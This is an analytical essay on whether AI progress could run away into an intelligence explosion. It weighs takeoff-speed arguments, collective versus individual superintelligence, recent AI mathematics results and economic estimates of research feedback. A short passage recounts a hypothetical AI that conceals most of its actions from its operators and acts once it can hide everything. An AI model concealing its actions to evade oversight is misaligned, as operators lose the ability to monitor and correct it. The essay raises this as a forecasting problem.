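The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that no level of capability will lead to sudden impacts. This goes further than Christiano, who still expects the slope to become extremely steep. They suggest that if AGI were such a momentous event, its arrival should be obvious, yet people disagree about whether it has already happened. They conclude that businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to act differently if a company announced it had built AGI, under any definition.

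The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their reason as being that AI's effects depend on long-term diffusion, as people and organisations learn to use it, rather than on breakthroughs. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says that AI has to cope with unusual cases to do real work. He thinks it will often have to learn these inside real organisations, which limits the speed of diffusion. Cotra asks whether more capable AI might instead apply what it learned in areas where data is easy to collect.

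Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect a delay between a new model and its effects on hospitals or law firms, but a much weaker reason to expect slow feedback in AI research, because the company that builds the model would also use it. Its staff know the model's faults, can change their own procedures, and have no customers to persuade. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that declaring a system to be AGI changes nothing by itself, but their argument leaves open whether automating the work of a few laboratories would change anything.

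### Telling a threshold from a slope

Christiano measures takeoff by the growth of economic output. This would work as a test only if growth changed early enough for people to act on it. Yudkowsky expects that it wouldn't, because regulation and slow adoption would keep output on its usual path until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission.

A laboratory could learn more by comparing its own models. Suppose AI research suddenly becomes ten times as fast after a new model arrives. The staff could give the previous model, from a few months earlier, the same computers and research problems. If the old model made research seven or eight times as fast, the improvement was gradual, and the laboratory had been slow to use what it had. If the old model made almost no difference, the new one had crossed a threshold. Christiano suggests measuring how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task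 falls. Yudkowsky agrees that this would be interesting to know but doubts that it tracks anything important.

The comparison would also fail if a model hid its abilities. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can conceal 95 per cent of what it does from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. A slightly better AI that could conceal everything might act at once, so behaviour could change abruptly even though ability had barely improved.

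## Whether a group of people is superintelligent in the relevant sense

Critics of the human-level threshold say companies and scientific fields are already superhuman, so an AI that equals one person adds little. Defenders of a fast takeoff often answer that a group is the wrong kind of superhuman system. The usual terms for this dispute come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

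A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a software copy of a brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original and could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance across many very general fields vastly exceeds that of any current system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

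The word "current" in Bostrom's definition rules out every company and research field that existed when he wrote. His example of a collective superintelligence is an imaginary planet with a million times the Earth's population, where 700,000 people of Newton's or Einstein's calibre would be alive at once. But he allows that today's humanity comes close to being superintelligent by Stone Age standards, so whether a group counts as superintelligent depends partly on what it is compared with.

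For an intelligence explosion, it matters more whether a single AI could do something for AI research that no existing group can. Bostrom expects that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so all three could reach the same results. He also thinks that some problems may be practically impossible for human-like minds, however many there are and however fast they run, and that only a quality superintelligence could solve them directly. If AI research contains many such problems, the ability of existing groups is a poor guide to what AI will do.

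### Better at everything, or only at what matters

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* quotes and disputes two reasons Luke Muehlhauser gave for not counting organisations as superhuman. The first was that organisations aren't versatile enough. He called an agent superhuman if it was at least as good as people at nearly every skill they use to achieve their goals, including social manipulation and composing music. Some organisations are better than the median person at digging oil wells, but he didn't think any were better than people at everything.

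His second reason was that organisations are made up of people and share their limits. People often reason badly, and a human brain has to fit inside a skull, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

The post answers the first reason by arguing that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count. This seems right, because an oil company can be good at finding oil without being able to write a novel. Muehlhauser listed AI research among the things organisations aren't usually best at, but organisations build all the leading AI systems, and no individual could build one alone.

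Muehlhauser's test may also exclude AIs. Kelly argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions and that no single entity will do everything better than people. He compared it to physical strength, where machines as a class outperform people at running, lifting and cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at everything. His claim looks less certain now that a single AI model can write software, prove theorems and compose verse. Still, a system could transform research long before it passed Muehlhauser's test.

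The post answers the second reason by pointing out that many organisations already have warehouses full of computers. But until recently, as with Intel's faster chips, more calculation didn't make anyone in those organisations better at deciding what to calculate. Muehlhauser's second reason is therefore a good reason to expect organisations to improve more slowly than AIs might, but it doesn't show that an AI that had just matched one employee would be more capable than an organisation.

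One commenter on the post said that organisations get severely diminishing returns from extra members as they grow, and another replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." The reply is fair, since a group can waste most of its members' ability and still do far more than any one of them could alone.

### More scientists or more time

Yudkowsky thinks that adding people to a group is enormously wasteful. In his 2013 paper on the returns from investing in intelligence, he argues that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown vastly, but he admits that he is judging most fields from a great distance. He also says that a startup of ten people often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand.

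He considers several explanations. Problems may get harder about as fast as fields add scientists. Or discoveries may have to build on one another, so that beyond a certain number, additional scientists have nothing useful to do until someone completes the next step. He also considers social causes. Established scientists may defend old theories until they retire. An organisation may have room for only one to five "heroes" who feel free to do something important, while everyone else holds back. Universities may not know how to train people to be scientists, even though they grant them doctorates.

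The poor performance of large groups supports a fast takeoff only if its causes are mostly specific to humans, and Yudkowsky's evidence doesn't establish that they are. The same condition applies in his dispute with Chollet about the record of science.

If adding researchers to a field brings diminishing returns, greater speed would help an AI more than additional copies would. Suppose a field's output grows with the square root of the number of its researchers, so that 10,000 researchers produce 100 times as much as one. If output is also proportional to thinking speed, a single AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could match the whole field, while an AI that ran at human speed would need 10,000 copies. Adding a single AI at human speed to the field would raise its output by only 0.005 per cent. On these assumptions, the threshold for matching a whole field is much closer than the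 number of researchers suggests, but only for an AI that can do all the work quickly, including any experiments.

### Kasparov versus the World

Yudkowsky's most vivid example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played over the internet against the World Team, which anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put so much effort into anything, and later called it the greatest game in the history of chess.

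Yudkowsky thinks collaboration helped the team play far better than its best members could have played alone. But by his estimate the voters together had about 10<sup>18</sup> synapses (connections between neurons), and they lost to one man with about 10<sup>14</sup>. He attributes the loss to how little people can pass on to each other. A player who had analysed a position could describe his conclusions, but he couldn't copy his state of mind into a hundred other people and have each explore a different variation. The team also couldn't copy its best player's skill to everyone else, but AIs might be able to copy both skills and states of mind.

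The synapse count makes the team's defeat look worse than it was. Most of the voters were far too weak to add anything to the analysis. Kasparov was also reading the team's public forum during the game, so he could see its plans without revealing his own. Yudkowsky learned about this later and added a note saying it substantially weakens the evidence.

Voting is also an unusual way to organise difficult work. A laboratory, for example, doesn't let everyone who is interested vote on its next experiment. The objection from companies and science is about people together with their tools, and in 1997, two years before the game, a small group of engineers at IBM had already beaten Kasparov in a match by building the chess computer Deep Blue.

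The game does show that the number of minds, or of synapses, is a poor measure of what a group can do. An exceptional individual can beat a crowd at a task where one very good idea is worth more than thousands of mediocre ones. That is a reason to take seriously an AI that is as good at research as Kasparov was at chess, especially since its owner could copy it. It is much weaker evidence that an AI equal to an ordinary researcher would outdo a research field.

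### Experiments on human groups

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. In the first of two experiments, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. This factor also predicted how well a group would then play draughts against a computer, whereas the intelligence of individual members hardly did. Members of the more successful groups were better at reading emotions and took more equal turns in conversation.

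Researchers have since disagreed about what this factor is. *Smart Groups of Smart People* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reports three studies with 312 people, in which members' IQs explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups and equal turn-taking made no difference. But *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl et al., 2021) pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, which depended more on how members worked together than on their skill.

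This disagreement bears on Muehlhauser's claim that members' brains limit their organisations. If Riedl and colleagues are right, a group can become more capable through better organisation, without cleverer members. Bates and Gupta's view implies that groups can gain little except by finding cleverer people, which would give an AI that can make itself cleverer an advantage no human group can copy. But all these studies compare small groups with each other, so they don't show how a research field of 30,000 people compares with one very able mind.

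Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied real research on a much larger scale. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. To find out whether a paper changed the direction of its field, they looked at the later papers that cited it. If those papers ignored the earlier work that it had built on, it had probably replaced that work. If they cited both, it had probably only extended it. Their measure of disruption is

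D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b is the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and c is the number that cite only its sources. With 60 later papers in the first group and 20 in each of the others, D is 0.4.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Most of the effect remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so differences between the scientists who prefer each kind of team can't explain most of it. This supports Yudkowsky's impression that large groups are poor at producing new directions. But disruption is measured from citations, which are only a rough guide to originality, and even a team of three reads the journals, uses instruments that others invented and depends on larger teams to develop what it finds. The results are about how a scientific community should divide itself into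 teams, and they give no reason to think that an isolated genius would do better than the community.

### Dogs and relativity

Even if groups are inefficient, they might still be able to think anything an AI can think, given enough time. Hall argues in a Foresight Institute essay that anyone who disagrees has to believe in a kind of intelligence that people could write the first version of and a computer could run, but that no arrangement of intelligent people could simulate, however fast they thought.

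Nobody can meet this challenge if it is taken literally, because people can carry out the instructions of any computer program with pencil and paper, one step at a time. A large enough group of sufficiently fast and patient people could therefore work out anything an AI can, by doing every calculation that the AI's computer does.

A simple argument also supports the view Hall disputes. A pack of dogs would never discover the theory of relativity, however long it tried, and people might be to future AIs as dogs are to people. Hall's defenders can answer that dogs can't follow a program. On their account, people have passed the mental watershed Hall described and dogs haven't, and the only improvements possible beyond it are more speed and more memory.

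The phrase "however fast they ran" hides the difficulty, which is speed. A modern AI chip does roughly 10<sup>15</sup> simple calculations a second. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation each second, they would need about 14 years to do what the chip does in an hour. A group that could do something only this slowly can't do it in any sense that matters for the speed of a takeoff.

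The people doing the arithmetic also wouldn't need to understand the result. The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980 by imagining a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules. Hall's argument shows that people could reproduce an AI's output. His further claim, that they could eventually understand everything it discovered, needs other evidence, and recent results in mathematics provide some.

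### Problems that the mathematical community had not solved

Mathematics is a good field for testing whether AI has overtaken a whole community, because mathematicians keep lists of problems that none of them has solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of these problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test built from 68 that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, chose ones he thought were both important and difficult. An AI had 72 hours and a budget of $300 to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

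Of five models, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247, a success rate of 3 per cent on problems nobody had solved before. It solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, bringing the total to 5 of 68 for over $220,000 worth of computing. The test was also harder than ordinary mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. One earlier AI proof of an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines of Lean.

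Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that the count had risen to 17 of the 68 by 29 October. This includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but OpenAI had solved many of the problems at once as part of a much larger set of results.

OpenAI released that set of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model, on 6 October. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction in two others that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

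Checking the rest has been slow. In late November, only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. The company says there are thousands of them, so the model evidently failed much more often than it succeeded.

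Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof and the written paper don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

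The strongest result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics ran several independent checking programs and certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. One critic's claim to have found a fatal flaw spread widely online, but *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that experts consider that the proof has held up.

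Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis, although the attempt had produced a lesser result. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035 a week before the announcement.

### Whether AI has overtaken the community

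The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can now help to achieve what the whole mathematical community had failed to achieve for over 150 years, but weaker evidence that an AI has overtaken the community by itself. Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof for a similar but simpler problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that one of Stepanov's steps doesn't work for whole numbers, and that Alpöge says he found a substitute for it. Claude worked out a crucial detail of the substitute and then, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me". Someone who shares Chollet's view of intelligence could fairly say that civilisation proved the theorem with a new tool.

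However, that description fits almost any result, and it becomes less informative as the tool does more of the work. It is also getting harder to find a community that works without AI for comparison. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI in April 2026, and 25 per cent did in August. In 6 per cent of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

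A list of unsolved problems also shows only where AI succeeds after people have failed. It leaves out whatever mathematicians do well and AI does badly, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. That gap may be shrinking too. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own problems, because the questions were so specialised, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

The proof also tests Hall's claim about understanding. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, said that no human yet fully understands it (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it massively. Something similar has already happened with the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced proofs in October that it is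 false, and a month later there was a simpler proof, described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026). So Hall may be right that people can follow what AIs discover. But if AIs make discoveries faster than people can absorb them, people could eventually understand every discovery and still fall behind.

Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by warning that the same methods should make AI very good at anything it can definitely test, including making better AI. This is plausible for parts of AI research where a computer can measure the result immediately, such as making a program run faster. But mathematics, like Go, is unusually well suited to AI because a Lean proof is either valid or not. In 2013, Yudkowsky described mathematics as limited only by how fast its researchers think. Ideas for training AI models, by contrast, may need long experiments.

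AI's abilities can be very uneven. In the same month that an AI helped produce the Riemann proof, which the whole mathematical community had failed to find, METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, so no AI could yet do everything that one leading AI researcher does. AI may therefore reach the individual and collective thresholds in different orders in different fields, although people usually assume that the individual threshold comes first.

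## Whether the feedback is strong enough to run away

When AIs do AI research, each improvement to them adds to the research workforce, which speeds up the work. But people and AIs tend to find the easier improvements first, so the next one usually takes more effort. Progress runs away only if the workforce keeps growing faster than the difficulty. This holds whether the process started with one artificial scientist, a community of them or AIs gradually taking over research tasks.

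### The condition for a runaway

Economists often study research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let L be the size of the research workforce. In the model, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to

L<sup>a</sup> / A<sup>b</sup>.

The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. If a is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace. Usually a is lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If a is 0.5, doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 41 per cent. The exponent b measures how quickly the problems get harder. If b is 0.5, each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same researchers improve it 29 per cent more slowly.

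Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed number of computers. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>a−b</sup>. Growth speeds up as the software improves if a is larger than b, that is, if r = a/b is greater than 1.

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. With a = 0.35 and b = 0.5, r is 0.7. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>−0.15</sup>, or about 0.9, so each takes about 11 per cent longer than the last. (In the earlier model of AI generations, d/q would be 0.93 in the first case and 1.11 in the second.) Problems get harder at the same rate in both cases, so diminishing returns alone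 don't rule out a runaway.

The table assumes the first doubling takes six months, roughly the rate of software progress in early 2025 according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A thousandfold gain is ten doublings.

| a | b | r | Each doubling takes | First thousandfold gain | Second thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 11% longer than the last | 8.3 years | 24 years |
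| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | the same time | 5 years | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% less time | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 29% less time | 20 months | 19 days |

If r is 1.2, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about seven and a half years, so the model must stop applying before then. Whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes little difference for the first thousandfold gain, but it makes an enormous difference later if the software can still improve that much.

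The speed of the takeoff also depends on how much research speeds up when AIs first take it over. Forethought argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, its developers could run orders of magnitude more artificial researchers than there are leading human researchers. Making progress ten times as fast would take a workforce 46 times as large if a = 0.6, or about 720 times as large if a = 0.35. After a tenfold jump, the first thousandfold gain would take about four and a half months if r is 1.2 and ten months if r is 0.7. So if developers can speed up research tenfold, a takeoff could happen within months even with r below 1, though progress would slow down afterwards.

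### What Moore's law cost

Thorstad thinks defenders of an intelligence explosion mostly assume the rapid, lasting growth their argument depends on. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary and that a few suggestive examples aren't enough to establish it.

His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, which leaves the deeper and warier ones. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

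Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate because the industry put in about eighteen times as much research effort.

This undermines one of Bostrom's arguments for a very fast takeoff. In a summary of Thorstad's paper, Riley Harris explains that Bostrom assumed roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If that were true, better designers would make the doublings come faster and faster. But the effort was growing all along, so the past doublings don't show that better designers would have this effect.

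The same figures also support the other side. From 1971 to 2014, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. If the number of chip designers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, it would have risen about three million-fold, when an eighteen-fold increase was enough to keep up the pace. Progress did not run away, because people designed the chips and putting more transistors on a chip did not increase the number of people available to design the next one.

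Research productivity can fall a long way even in a field where r is far above 1. The strength of the feedback depends on how much the output adds to the workforce, and in AI research it might add a great deal. But the r of 5 for transistors doesn't apply to software. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found an r of only about 0.32.

A commenter on the summary argued that standard economic growth models predict a runaway despite strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most kinds of work and the proceeds can pay for more AI. Another replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive. He gives them as one of five reasons for doubt and asks for a strong argument on the other side. A third asked what evidence he would accept other than an intelligence explosion itself. A reliable estimate of r for AI research would be an obvious candidate.

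Thorstad also argues that ability grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each area, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

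The model can allow for this. If the effective workforce grows only as fast as A<sup>c</sup>, with c below 1, a runaway requires r to be greater than 1/c. For example, if c is 0.5, r has to exceed 2. But c could be close to 1 even if each AI gets only slightly cleverer, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more copies. Thorstad's point therefore weakens the case for a runaway most if, in AI research, more researchers can't substitute for cleverer ones.

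Like Chalmers's example of Turing, estimates of r describe a particular stretch of history, and a and b might be quite different after software has become another thousand times as efficient. (Thorstad has a further objection to the example, which is that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.)

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers look for a field in which technology improved at a steady rate while the research workforce grew. A steady rate means that the growing workforce just offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In that case, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, or the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

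Computer chess has the best data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Stockfish, a strong chess program whose code is public. Whenever developers add an innovation to Stockfish, they estimate how much it raises the program's rating. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating by the same amount, and measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly too low for a runaway, but the margin of error includes 1.

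Epoch AI also examined computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Its middle estimates were above 1 in all four fields, though none clearly so. For each field it had only an average rate of improvement, and it measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers.

Forethought concluded that r is probably above 1 for AI software. It compared growth in the number of researchers with several measures of software progress. The computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every 8 months, and the cost of running such a model about every 3.6 months. The second figure partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so Forethought settled on six months for software alone. Progress elsewhere varied widely. Efficiency in training an AI to play the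 video game Dota doubled every 25 days, but nearly half of all families of algorithms had barely improved for decades.

The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published at the end of October. Earlier studies mostly used the cost of training AI, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running it. Tadepalli therefore gave most weight to the cost of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The paper also lists 2025 estimates by Davidson and Houlden and by Ho and Whitfill.

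| Field | Source | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several AI fields | Forethought | – | 1–4 |
| AI, mainly running costs | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The estimates of r are all close enough to 1 that small changes in the data can change the answer. Tadepalli assumes that research staff at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. On that assumption, r is 1.6 if software efficiency doubles every six months, and 2.7 if it improves tenfold a year, as one recent estimate suggests.

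But r could also be as low as 0.1. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without certain innovations to find out where past progress came from. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that save more computing the larger the model is contributed a factor of about 2,700, and all the other changes together contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

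If this is right, most software progress depended on computers getting bigger, and researchers with a fixed number of computers might not have achieved it. In an extreme version, software can improve a model only up to a limit set by its hardware, and going further requires more chips. A software runaway could still begin, because today's computers are enormous and AIs might discover many innovations that work at the present scale. But the historical rate of progress would greatly overstate how far AIs could get without new hardware.

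### Doing more tasks, or doing them more cheaply

The basic model also treats a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the model were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does.

Tadepalli replaces the single measure of progress with two. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that an AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. Each has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1 for a runaway. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AIs quickly finish the tasks they can do, then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves fast enough, a nearly fixed population of AIs has to cover more and more tasks.

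In this model, a runaway can happen even though AI never does every research task, provided the share left to people shrinks fast enough. But growing capability can't make up for software that remains expensive to run.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After allowing for the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 for capability, with a very wide range of 0.60 to 8.22.

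That figure depends on the assumption that length is what makes a task hard. Choosing a promising research direction may take an experienced scientist an afternoon, but an AI that can do programming tasks of that length might still choose badly. If the last tasks left to humans are like this, their share could shrink much more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The results are more informative about which condition is likely to fail. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the combinations. No runaway occurred in the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress, while one occurred in 85 per cent of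 the fifth with the fastest. The most useful thing to find out would therefore be how fast the compute needed to run AI at a given level of performance is falling.

### The computers that experiments need

All these conditions leave out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A million artificial researchers might have plenty of ideas for training a better model but not enough computing power to test them.

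*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) added experiments to the model. The result depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra computing, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ.

If σ is above 1, researchers who are short of computers can largely make up for it by designing better experiments, and the condition for a runaway is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of computers limits research however many researchers there are, so a runaway would require problems to get easier as the software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers would then eventually cause an explosion without AI.

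When σ is exactly 1, a runaway requires r to exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of computing in research. So r must be above 2 if computing and thinking count equally, and above 3 if computing counts for two-thirds. Most of the estimates in the table would then be too low.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If thinking and computing can easily replace each other, the companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which is high enough to allow a runaway.

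But larger models may need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best model, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ so much because the price of a unit of computing has fallen, while the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages.

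The data can't show which result is right. They contain only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing most of the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate is that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. The error wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

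There is still reason to take that estimate seriously, because Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that many innovations show their full value only in large models, so a small test may not reveal it. But Forethought notes that past improvements in algorithms reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. Researchers can also learn about a large model from small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu hold this advantage constant, but artificial researchers might get better at learning from small models, and then a fixed number of computers would support a growing number of useful experiments.

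Commenters on Thorstad's paper made a similar argument about bottlenecks in general. One said that intelligent search tends to find ways around them, and that the same objection would have ruled out superhuman chess programs. Another said that a laboratory short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. Laboratories can get around many shortages in these ways, though chess, like Go, gives a program instant feedback. Training time also limits AI research, unless developers learn to train models faster or improve them without retraining them from scratch.

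*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a second kind of feedback, in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more chips and data. This loop could produce a runaway even if software alone couldn't. It would be slower because it depends on factories, power stations, investors and public consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

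### Is it already happening?

Most estimates of r are for a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself with people still involved. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without growth in staff, computers or other outside inputs.

They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

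- how much software improves when research effort rises, which is r and which they set at 1;
- how much research effort rises when AI gains a point on the index;
- how many points AI gains when software improves, which they put at about 6.5 for each unit of growth on a logarithmic scale.

The product has to be greater than 1, so each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

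Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the real gain in productivity has been at most about 9 per cent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in April 2026 Anthropic's researchers said in a company survey that AI made them about four times as productive. If the gain was really fourfold, that works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points.

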